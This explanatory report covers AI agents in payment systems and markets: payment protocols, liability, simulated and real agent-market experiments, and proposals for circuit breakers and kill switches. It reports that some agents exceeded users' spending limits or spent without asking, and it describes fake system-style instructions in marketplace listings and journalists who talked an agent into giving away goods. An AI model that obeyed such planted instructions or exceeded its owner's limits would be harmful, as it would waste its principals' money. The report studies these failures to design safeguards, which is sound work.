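Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised passkeys, according to AP2's website. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* dates the announcement to May 2026 and adds that Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system it had developed with Google. The alliance can change the standard for future purchases, but it does not process payments, so it has no obvious way to stop one.

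### OpenAI, Stripe and the card networks

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, puts the limits into a payment token that replaces the card number. The example token in the protocol's *Delegate payment* is good for one purchase of up to $100, at one named shop, in one checkout session, before a set date. According to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, the payment provider refuses to release card details outside those limits. The provider also receives at least one risk signal with each request, such as a score for whether someone is testing stolen card numbers. The agent can cancel a checkout session, and an unused token expires.

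After a purchase, the shop is responsible. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves settlement, refunds and chargebacks to the shop and specifies that OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the seller that answers for the sale. If an agent in ChatGPT picks the wrong cartridge, the buyer therefore turns first to the shop, even though the shop did nothing wrong.

Visa and Mastercard run agent programmes too, and by June 2026 Visa had connected its programme to ChatGPT, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. Payments on their networks pass through the bank that issued the card, which can decline a purchase or block the card. A cardholder can also dispute a charge afterwards, through a routine process that long predates AI agents. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the shop through a chargeback.

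But it handles an agent's mistakes poorly. US federal rules let a credit-card holder dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The debit-card rules cover unauthorised transfers and bank errors, but not complaints about goods. They also generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave another person the means to make it, and it is unclear how that applies to software agents. Neither set of rules helps much if an honest shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

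At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This would put the loss on the company best able to fix the software. Someone would still have to prove what the instructions were, and a bank may see only what the agent spent.

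AP2's signed mandates would supply that proof, although the specification leaves disputes for others to handle. The proof could also count against the buyer. If the office manager signed a permission for any black cartridge under $50, and the agent bought a $40 black cartridge that does not fit her printer, the record shows that the agent stayed within its limits. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version of AP2 included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong choices the user had approved from those the user had not. That distinction is sensible when the user approves a particular cartridge, but it is harder to apply to a general permission, because the manager approved the limits and never saw which cartridge the agent chose.

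### x402: paying in seconds, without a bank

Coinbase created x402 in 2025 so that agents could pay over the web without an account or a card. An agent requests data from a server, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer, usually in USDC on Base. A service called a facilitator confirms the payment on the blockchain, and the server releases the data. The whole process takes seconds.

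The seller can refuse to deal with an agent and a facilitator can refuse to handle its payment, but neither has long to decide. The agent's owner can cap the loss by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. After the payment has gone through, Circle can freeze the USDC, as it did after the Binance theft, but that does not return the money. x402 payments have no card issuer that could order a chargeback, so the owner bears the cost of a mistake unless the seller chooses to refund it with a second payment.

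In July 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, announced that the x402 Foundation, set up to govern the standard, had begun operating. The new foundation has roughly 40 members, including Coinbase, Circle, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. International Business Times reports that the US government has issued no rules of its own.

The foundation that governs the x402 standard does not process payments, so it appears to have no emergency authority over them. Some of its members can intervene in their own part of the system. If a flaw in the standard made agents everywhere pay twice, these companies would have to act separately or quickly agree on a common response. Nobody seems able to stop all x402 payments with one decision, as a stock exchange's operator can stop its whole market.

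### Five hundred wrong cartridges

Suppose the office's agent misreads the printer's model number and buys a cartridge that does not fit, for $40. It then checks the stock list, which still shows no suitable cartridge, so it orders another. It repeats this every five minutes from 6 p.m. on Friday until somebody notices at about 11:40 a.m. on Sunday. By then it has placed 500 orders totalling $20,000.

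Each order looks normal, since the shop is honest, the product is real and the price is fair. A limit on the price of each order does nothing. Other limits would have stopped the agent at very different points:

| Limit in force | Wrong orders | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for each order | 500 | $20,000 |
| $200 for each calendar day | 15 | $600 |
| $400 in the agent's wallet | 10 | $400 |
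| A new signature from the manager for each order | 1 | $40 |
| An exact product code, checked by the shop | 0 | $0 |

The last row assumes that the manager entered the right code herself. If the agent filled it in and she signed without looking, the shop's check would pass.

Under AP2, the agent should have needed new permission after the first order, if somebody enforced the rule against reusing a permission. The Agentic Commerce Protocol also limits each token to one purchase, but 500 tokens of $50 each would still allow the agent to spend the whole $20,000, so the outcome would depend on whether the software asked a person before requesting each token. Under x402, the wallet's balance would determine how much the agent could spend.

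If an agent sends all its orders to one shop, the shop can notice, for example, that an office has bought 20 identical cartridges in one evening. If the agent spreads the orders over 500 shops, each shop sees a single ordinary sale, and only the marketplace or the payment provider could notice the pattern. A cap on total spending therefore works best on the buyer's side, where all the payments can be counted together. A buyer who uses several cards or wallets needs one cap that covers them all.

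On Sunday the manager asks for her money back. Suppose the shops have not yet sent 350 of the cartridges. Cancelling those orders returns $14,000 and costs the shops little. The other 150, worth $6,000, are on their way. If the shops accept returns for a fee of $8 each, the office loses $1,200. If they refuse, she can start 150 card disputes but will struggle to win them, because the shops delivered what her agent ordered.

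An operator could force the shops to take back everything the office ordered by mistake, but the shops would then bear the cost. The exchanges let most of Knight Capital's trades stand in 2012 because they were at ordinary prices, and the same reasoning applies here. A marketplace could do better by holding the third identical order in an hour until a person confirms it. Some restaurants and factories place such orders intentionally, so they should be able to lift the hold easily.

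A buyer of data through x402 has nothing to send back. If the agent had bought the same $40 report 500 times, the seller would have had almost no extra costs and could afford to refund 499 of the payments, but nothing in the payment system would require it to.

### Compensation instead of reversal

The Agentic Risk Standard is meant to protect the buyer while letting the completed deal stand. Hua, Peng and colleagues, a group from universities, AI laboratories and two companies in the agent business, published it in *Quantifying Trust* in April 2026. They propose settling before the job begins who will pay if it goes wrong.

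The standard separates an agent's fee from the money the agent handles. For a job such as writing a report, the buyer risks only the fee. An escrow account holds the fee, and an evaluator releases it to the provider if the work meets the agreed terms, or refunds it if not. When an agent trades or exchanges money, the buyer must also hand over the funds before seeing the result. Escrowing the fee doesn't protect those funds, so the standard adds an underwriter, which works like an insurer.

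In Hua and colleagues' example, a user named Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He and the provider agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter offers cover for a premium of 20 cents if the provider puts up $1 of collateral. Once Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral, the standard allows the $10 to be released. The agent then makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.

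If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, Andy files a claim. The underwriter pays

min(*L*, limit),

where *L* is his loss and the limit is the most the policy will pay. The provider may lose its collateral, which offsets part of the underwriter's payment. The bank on the other side of the exchange keeps its deal. By contrast, cancelling the nickel trades in 2022 put much of the cost on the sellers.

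The standard allows a job to be unwound only if it stops before the money has gone out. The provider then gets its collateral back, and Andy may get his premium back if the agreement allows it. If he declines the cover, or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person signs a statement accepting the full risk.

The example also gives a rough idea of how reliable the agent would have to be. Suppose a failure loses the whole $10, the policy covers all of it, and the underwriter gets the $1 of collateral. Each failure then costs the underwriter $9. If *p* is the chance of failure, its expected profit before running costs is

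$0.20 − *p* × $9,

which equals zero when *p* is about 2.2%. A less reliable agent would need a higher premium or more collateral.

Suppose the underwriter covered each cartridge order on the same terms, for a premium of 80 cents and collateral of $4. If each order had a 2.2% chance of failure, it would expect about 11 bad orders in 500. But one misread model number made all 500 orders wrong. If the cartridges are worthless to the office, the underwriter pays out $20,000, keeps $2,000 of collateral and $400 of premiums, and loses $17,600. It could limit total cover to $5,000, but then the office would bear the other $15,000.

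It would be better for the underwriter to stop approving payments. Under the standard, when an assistant agent acts for a person, covered money is released only if the assistant and either the person or the underwriter approve. While the manager is away, the underwriter could refuse the third identical order and wait for her. Because its own money is at risk, it would have more reason to do this than many shops and payment networks have to stop a customer from spending.

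The underwriter also has an interest in refusing claims. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI agents, an insurer could cite a provider's lapsed safety certificate to refuse payment, as happens in cyber insurance. In the cartridge case, it would also be unclear whether the agent had failed at all, since it may have bought exactly what its agreement described. An evaluator has more difficulty deciding that an agent did a job wrong when the buyer described the job loosely.

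Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation and left others to price the risk. One of them, Chandler Fang, whose company T54 hosts the software, called it a "first step" in comments to Lichtenberg (2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Underwriters will struggle to set prices when many customers' agents run on the same model. If an update made thousands of agents misread model numbers on the same weekend, the claims would arrive together. An underwriter would then need enough reserves to cover its worst weekend, much as a clearing house sizes its default fund to cover the failure of its largest members.

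## Experiments with AI agents in simulated and real markets

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents act together, how well they judge offers, and whether a trading halt steadies them. They have mostly used simulated markets because few real markets yet have many agents on both sides.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study shopping agents. Some agents act for customers who want a meal or a contractor, and others act for the businesses. A customer's agent searches a catalogue, messages businesses, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The team ran each experiment five times, with models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

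A customer gets full value from an order that includes everything they asked for, and nothing from any other order. Suppose the dishes someone wants cost $20 on average. In the simulation, a suitable meal is worth twice that, $40. An offer at $24 leaves the customer $16 better off, and one at $17 leaves them $23 better off. But if the cheaper restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they asked for, they are $17 worse off.

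When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The most consistent fault, found in every model, was accepting the first offer, which agents did 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which did this least, took the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

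These rates don't show how much customers lost, because a customer who takes the first offer loses nothing if the later ones are no better. Another test gives some idea of the loss. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses explain part of the drop. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may explain some of its poor result.

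A marketplace could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a few seconds and delivering them together. The delay would barely affect shoppers. Agents might then favour the offer listed first in the message, but the stronger models showed little preference for the first business in a list of search results.

Each customer wanted something different, so the experiment cannot show whether agents herd. But if thousands of agents accept the first reply they receive, the fastest seller may get all their orders at once and be overwhelmed, as in the scenario Reid and colleagues imagined.

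Some businesses in the simulation invented awards or added text to their descriptions that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the business that used them. Another open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without any clear basis for choosing. More generally, researchers have found that many models do not reliably keep to spending limits set by their users, which is a reason to enforce limits outside the agent.

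Newer models will probably do better, so the percentages from 2025 are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform. But operators do not choose their customers' models, and some customers will use cheap or old ones.

### Real goods and unequal agents

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long classified market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent with a $100 budget then negotiated for each employee and closed deals without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

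Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market whose deals were not carried out. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

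People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. An operator that relied on complaints would therefore miss this disadvantage.

A poor bargain is not an emergency, however, and one would be hard to identify here with a rule based on price, because a broken bike has no market price for comparison. The lower price for the bike was 42% below the higher one, far beyond the thresholds at which American exchanges cancel trades in a single share, but nobody could say which of the two deals was the mistake.

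One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. As with the printer cartridges, asking for confirmation would have been fairer to the seller than cancelling the sale.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books in six offices. After a five-minute chat, agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A pause in trading would help with this only if the owners used it to tell their agents more.

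Anthropic's participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal, however, talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A minimum price that the agent could not change would have prevented this.

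### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

When many traders make independent mistakes, some buy too much and others too little, so the errors mostly cancel out, but shared errors do not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much trading behavior language models share. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remainder included reactions to recent trends and analysts' views.

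Let σ² be the variance of that remainder for one model, and ρ the average correlation between models. The variance of the average across *N* models is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N*.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so the average of ten models would have a variance of about 0.011, and the average of a thousand would still have a variance of 0.010. If the errors were independent, averaging ten models would reduce the variance to 0.0021.

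More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built them. The evidence is weaker than 21 comparisons would suggest, because the pairs Ross and colleagues compared all come from the same seven models. If the result holds, an operator could not make its market much safer just by admitting agents from several companies. More capable models might also stop accepting the first offer and still become more likely to move together.

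Acting alike is harmless, and even useful, when the agents are right about an asset's value. In a simulated market for one asset, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with agents running on one of three Claude and Gemini models. The more agents they added, the more closely the price followed the true value.

Every agent then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value rises to $120 while the price is still $100, an agent that accepts the comments values the asset at only about $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

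This was a severe test, and it had only three runs per condition. The comments told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they follow instructions. Nobody corrected the false claim, whereas in a real market a company could deny a rumour, and a halt would give it time to do so.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models into a type of laboratory market where human traders are known to create bubbles and crashes. Some of the markets contained copies of a single model, and others had several models competing. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that the models did not trade as people do. Past human panics may therefore be a poor guide to what agents will do.

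The right response may also depend on why prices are moving. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained trading programs, simpler than language models, on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Programs that followed the herd caused the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while those built to manipulate the market caused the fewest but longest. A brief halt might be enough for herding, but a manipulator would probably wait for trading to resume. Zheng calls the work a pilot, and it covered only three coins.

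### A halt, a cap and an exchange pause

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested halts and caps directly. They first measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, managed a holding of 300 shares. Each model answered 324 times, given varying recent prices and either no news or an unsourced headline that US regulators were investigating the company.

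DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna did nothing, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Up to 800 agents traded according to the measured probabilities, each deciding once every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100 and sold whenever it rose above.

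The fake headline caused a price fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300. The speed of the selling mattered more than the number of shares. The 400 agents in the main test held 120,000 shares between them. The market could absorb a sale of that size over ten minutes with a fall of only 2.6%, but the agents sold within about four minutes.

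The table gives the largest fall below $100, averaged across runs with 400 DeepSeek agents. The "large sale" is another trader's sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The last column starts with a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
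| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on holdings and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked best overall. It blocked agents' new orders as soon as the price fell unusually far within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. The exchange pause, modelled on limit up–limit down, never started after the fake headline because the agents sold gradually enough for the five-minute average that sets its price band to fall with the price.

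The limits barred an agent from holding more than 300 shares and from trading once it had lost 3%. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which forced an agent to sell at the same 3% loss. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A cap should therefore freeze a losing agent instead of forcing it to sell. That is harder if the agent trades with borrowed money, because its lender may insist on a sale before the loss grows.

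The freeze also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped trading among 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and still gave good protection when combined with the limits.

The simulation favours the freeze because it stopped only the agents, while the other traders, who always knew that the stock was worth $100, kept buying. In a marketplace where nearly all traders are agents, a freeze would stop the buyers too, and nobody would know the true value for certain. The simulated agents also could not learn to sell early to beat the freeze, so the experiment could not test for the magnet effect.

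For most runs, Wang and Saxena replayed answers they had collected beforehand. They checked this method by having Luna make live decisions after the fake headline, at prices its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten live runs, the same as in the replay.

Two of their variations come close to a delay and a cap on order size, although their controls did not include a deliberate delay or a fee. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash. Both effects wore off as the number of agents grew, so a delay or a size cap may only raise the number needed to cause a crash.

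### Agents in the markets of 2026

Small investors already use trading agents. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In a simulated market five times deeper than the standard one, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of those accounts, were enough for the fake headline to cause a crash in every run. Applying this result to real accounts means assuming that all 1,500 agents hold the same stock and decide as the same model does, in a market of that depth. The simulation also left out owners who might switch off their agents and traders who hedge in other markets.

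St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders think agents are a long way from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue. In June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

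The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are building a simulated market in which language-model agents will manage investment portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules (BIS's *Project Logos*, 2026). The project does not appear to have published results yet. A poster lists exploring interventions among the project's aims, and Breeden has suggested that the work could cover market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches.

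Project Logos would compare language-model managers with managers that follow fixed rules. Wang and Saxena compared markets with agents to markets without them, so they could not tell whether language models are more dangerous than the trading programs exchanges already deal with. A thousand simple programs with the same stop-loss can also crash a market. If both kinds of manager herd equally in Project Logos, operators may be able to keep many of their existing controls and concentrate on false news, which affects agents that read headlines but not programs that use only prices.

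## Proposals for emergency controls in agent economies

Researchers and officials have begun to propose emergency powers for markets where many traders are AI agents. Most of the proposals are outlines that list actions an operator might take, but seldom include how large a disturbance should trigger them, how long a halt may last or who can challenge it.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found that papers often mention kill switches and position limits but rarely describe them in enough detail to be reproduced. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

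### Twelve thousand switches in a minute

Reid and colleagues imagine a household energy market that is a useful test for the proposals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that suppliers A, B, C and D each serve 5,000 homes through one online marketplace. Every home pays £125 a month and can leave at any time. Four in five homes use a shopping agent, and all the agents run on the same model.

At 10 a.m. A cuts its price to £123. Within a minute, 12,000 agents switch their homes from the other three suppliers to A. A had bought electricity in advance for 5,000 homes and now has 17,000 to supply. The extra electricity costs more at short notice, so A raises its price to £130. All 16,000 homes with agents then switch to B, which still charges £125 and soon has the same problem. C and D are each left with electricity they bought for 4,000 homes that have gone.

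The first few hundred switches are ordinary competition, and stopping them would mainly protect the three more expensive suppliers. Switching becomes a problem when A has more customers than it can supply at £123, even though no agent has malfunctioned and nobody has lied. A good control would act at about that point and leave every home with electricity in the meantime.

*Digital Market Perfection*, by the legal scholar Van Loo (2019), describes automated assistants that would buy groceries and move bank accounts for consumers. It also discusses conglomerates as insurance against "a sudden exodus of customers". A company that sells many services can survive losing most of its energy customers, but a small supplier may not.

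### Automatic holds, then fees and pauses

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose three layers of oversight. In the first, automated overseers watch the market as it runs, enforce simple rules, and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or danger to the whole system. The second layer, also automated, can place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. In the third, human experts decide only cases that are new, complicated or especially important.

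A hold would do little harm in the energy market, because each home would stay with its old supplier until somebody decided whether to allow the switch. But the overseers would have to look for more than wrongdoing, since every switch is a legitimate purchase. They should also run on a different model from the shopping agents, or they might approve the switches for the same reasons the agents made them.

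Experts in the human layer would need 400 hours to review the 12,000 switches at two minutes each. They would instead have to treat the surge as one event and make one decision about it, so the automated layers must first detect that the switches are related.

Several of the same researchers proposed circuit breakers a few months later in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a more distant danger. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many narrower agents working together. They therefore propose keeping agents in a partly closed market whose operators control its connections to the outside world.

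The proposed circuit breakers would respond to events such as volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource. The mildest response would raise fees or limit the number of requests for particular fast agents or one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity.

Limiting fast agents would achieve nothing in the energy market, because each agent switches only once. A limit on the whole energy section would work much better. If the marketplace accepted only 100 switches a minute, the surge would take two hours. After five minutes A would have 500 new customers instead of 12,000, and could raise its price before the rest signed.

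A temporary fee might also work. Moving to A saves a home £24 a year, so a £30 fee would exceed the first year's saving. A home that could save £10 a month elsewhere would still gain by switching. However, an agent that compared only monthly prices would ignore the fee and cost its owner money.

A full pause would be excessive here, and the term "non-essential" is vague. Most of the 20,000 homes could wait a day to change supplier, but a family moving into an empty house could not.

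### Cutting off the money

An authority could also control agents' payments instead of intervening in the marketplace. Denton explored this idea in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. Most payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies. These firms already have to watch for money laundering and block payments that break sanctions, and Denton suggests that authorities adapt these controls to AI agents.

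Authorities could require owners to register the wallets that their agents control, and limit how much an agent may spend or what it may buy. Payment firms could flag unusual activity. Authorities could also prepare powers to deny agents access to payments in "high-risk situations", while people's own payments continue. Denton leaves open who would hold these powers, but suggests the central bank where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators for registering wallets, or a new authority for AI agents.

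Payment controls still apply when an agent moves to another shop, and they can also limit everyday mistakes. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a tip and a priority fee, without asking first.

Payment controls would work badly in the energy market. A spending cap could not be set below £123 a month, because no household could manage with less. No single wallet would look suspicious, because each agent makes one normal payment. The first bill might not arrive for a month, and the agents could have switched contracts many times by then. If an authority cut off every agent's payments at 10.01, the agents would immediately be unable to buy food and medicine, but the energy contracts would continue.

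Payment firms would also need to know which payments come from agents. Perplexity's shopping assistant works through the customer's own browser, so its card payments may look like the customer's. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency. Denton answers that most economic activity still depends on ordinary money, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop chokepoints, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The October 2026 theft from Binance partly supports this. Tether and Circle froze about $2.6 billion of the $6.3 billion stolen, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could do the same.

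### The Bank of England considers a kill switch

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Seers (2026) reported the speech as a shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

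Breeden raised a question rather than announcing a policy, and she did not give a threshold or say who would decide. She also listed unsolved problems with agents' payments, including how to settle disputes and who should pay for mistakes. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change for AI agents.

Her question about halts concerned financial trading, so the answer might not help an energy marketplace. Van Loo found that the US agencies regulating automated assistants for consumer protection and competition did not consider the wider economy, while the regulators responsible for the wider economy had no jurisdiction over the assistants. Regulators could miss a mass switch between energy suppliers for the same reason. American politicians have so far asked about finance too. According to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's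 chairman 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and similar behaviour by trading agents at brokerages.

The Bank would have a clearer reason to act if the agents moved savings instead of energy contracts. If 12,000 agents each moved £20,000 to a bank that had just raised its interest rate, £240 million would leave the other banks within a minute. A kill switch could stop this, but it might also stop the same agents from paying their owners' rent.

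Some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group from finance, technology companies and universities, have raised this kind of objection. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that they questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system also held up payments across the financial system. Members of another working group thought firms might need predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk uses of AI.

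The objection is a good argument against a crude switch, but a narrower one might avoid most of the harm. In 1980, the silver exchanges let traders close existing positions but not open new ones. An authority could similarly let agents pay for things their owners had already agreed to buy, while blocking new contracts and large transfers between savings accounts. Payment firms would then need to know what each payment was for, and Denton's restricted-purpose wallets might provide that information. The authority would also have to define the permitted payments beforehand, because nobody could sort them during a bank run.

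By June the members were discussing customers' agents as well as banks' own systems, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One member suggested that agents which drive customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches. One working group also wanted supervisors to ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, not only whether each firm uses them safely. These are members' views, not Bank policy. The Bank planned to publish the groups' final work later in 2026.

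Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

### Delays, and breakers that cover several marketplaces

The energy scenario is adapted from one by Reid and colleagues, so their study is the closest to it. The study makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything. They assume that several organisations have agreed to common rules for a shared marketplace and that its infrastructure enforces those rules.

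One control is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. Reid and colleagues, who cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) for this idea, expect a delay to damp feedback by giving sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond.

Whether it does so depends on what the seller can see and do during the delay. Suppose every switch takes effect an hour after the agent requests it, and A learns of the request only when the switch happens. A still gets its 12,000 new customers, at 11.01 instead of 10.01. It might get more, because it would keep advertising £123 for the whole hour while other agents noticed the offer. Such a delay could make the swings between suppliers larger.

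If A sees the requests as they arrive, it can accept the first 1,500 and withdraw the offer at 10.01. The other agents can then look again before anything has changed. The operator could also vary the delay at random, so the requests arrive over an hour. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, crashes became rarer when agents acted at different intervals.

Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers that work in stages. The operator would measure how many agents were switching together across marketplaces, then slow or pause them. The measurement has to cover several marketplaces because, if one halts energy contracts, its agents may try another. A site that normally handles 200 switches a day could then receive thousands at once.

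Operators would have to act together to stop agents everywhere, and Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had convened them to arrange it. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. A supplier that lost a day's sales might sue, and competing operators that agreed to halt trading at the same time might worry about competition law. American stock exchanges can pause trading in a share on every exchange because they follow a common plan approved by the SEC.

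An operator might need less cooperation if every marketplace depends on the same service. For example, if a central register records which supplier serves each home, whoever runs it could limit changes of supplier to 100 a minute, whichever marketplace the agents had used. Payment networks could play a similar role in shopping, as could a blockchain in token trading. But the Consortium's objection applies here too, because such a service could stop a whole market by mistake.

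### When is switching abnormal?

Stock exchanges trigger halts when prices move too far, but the same rule would fail in the energy market. A's first price cut was 1.6% and its later increase was 5.7%. Neither change would have reached even the 7% threshold for American shares, although most homes changed supplier twice. Many things that agents buy, such as a repair or a piece of research, have no standard price.

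The operator could instead count supplier switches. If 200 homes switch on an average day, 12,000 in a minute is abnormal. But 300 in a minute might be a genuine response to a good offer, and a new marketplace has no history to judge by. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes thresholds that agents must meet for different levels of economic activity, acknowledges a similar difficulty. Thresholds that are too low undermine safety, thresholds that are too high restrict trade, and only evidence can show where to set them. Some of that evidence could come from the trials that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, in which agents would, for example, manage a university campus's energy grid under supervision.

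Because emergencies are rare, even an accurate circuit breaker can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a breaker checks the market every minute and halts trading by mistake once in every 10,000 calm minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there would be about 53 mistaken halts a year. If there were also two real emergencies a year, more than 95% of the halts would be mistakes. Staff who see a false alarm every week may start switching the control off, as the London Metal Exchange's staff did with its price bands.

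This is a good reason to start with a mild response, as Reid et al. and the DeepMind researchers suggest. If the first step only caps switches at 100 a minute, a false alarm does most homes no harm. The operator can reserve a full pause for cases where the cap has not helped.

Some triggers could also punish honest sellers. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace prevent collusion by watching for matching price rises and automatically suspending the agents involved. Yet all four energy suppliers would probably raise their prices together if a cold day made wholesale electricity more expensive. The marketplace would need to check their costs first, or it might suspend them all.

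For the energy market, the supplier's own capacity may be a better trigger than any measure of normal behaviour. A could tell the marketplace that it can take 1,500 more homes at £123. After 1,500 homes had switched, the marketplace would close the offer and tell the remaining agents. This resembles the quotas that Reid and colleagues suggest for shared resources. It also protects B, C and D, which could lose no more than 1,500 customers between them to A's offer. A capacity limit would not work for the savings accounts, because a bank that wants deposits may be happy to take all £240 million.

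### Secret thresholds and interested operators

Tomašev and colleagues want to withhold the details of monitoring and oversight from all agents in the market, much as Reid and colleagues would hide some triggers. Publishing a limit of 1,500 places, for example, would encourage agents to rush for them.

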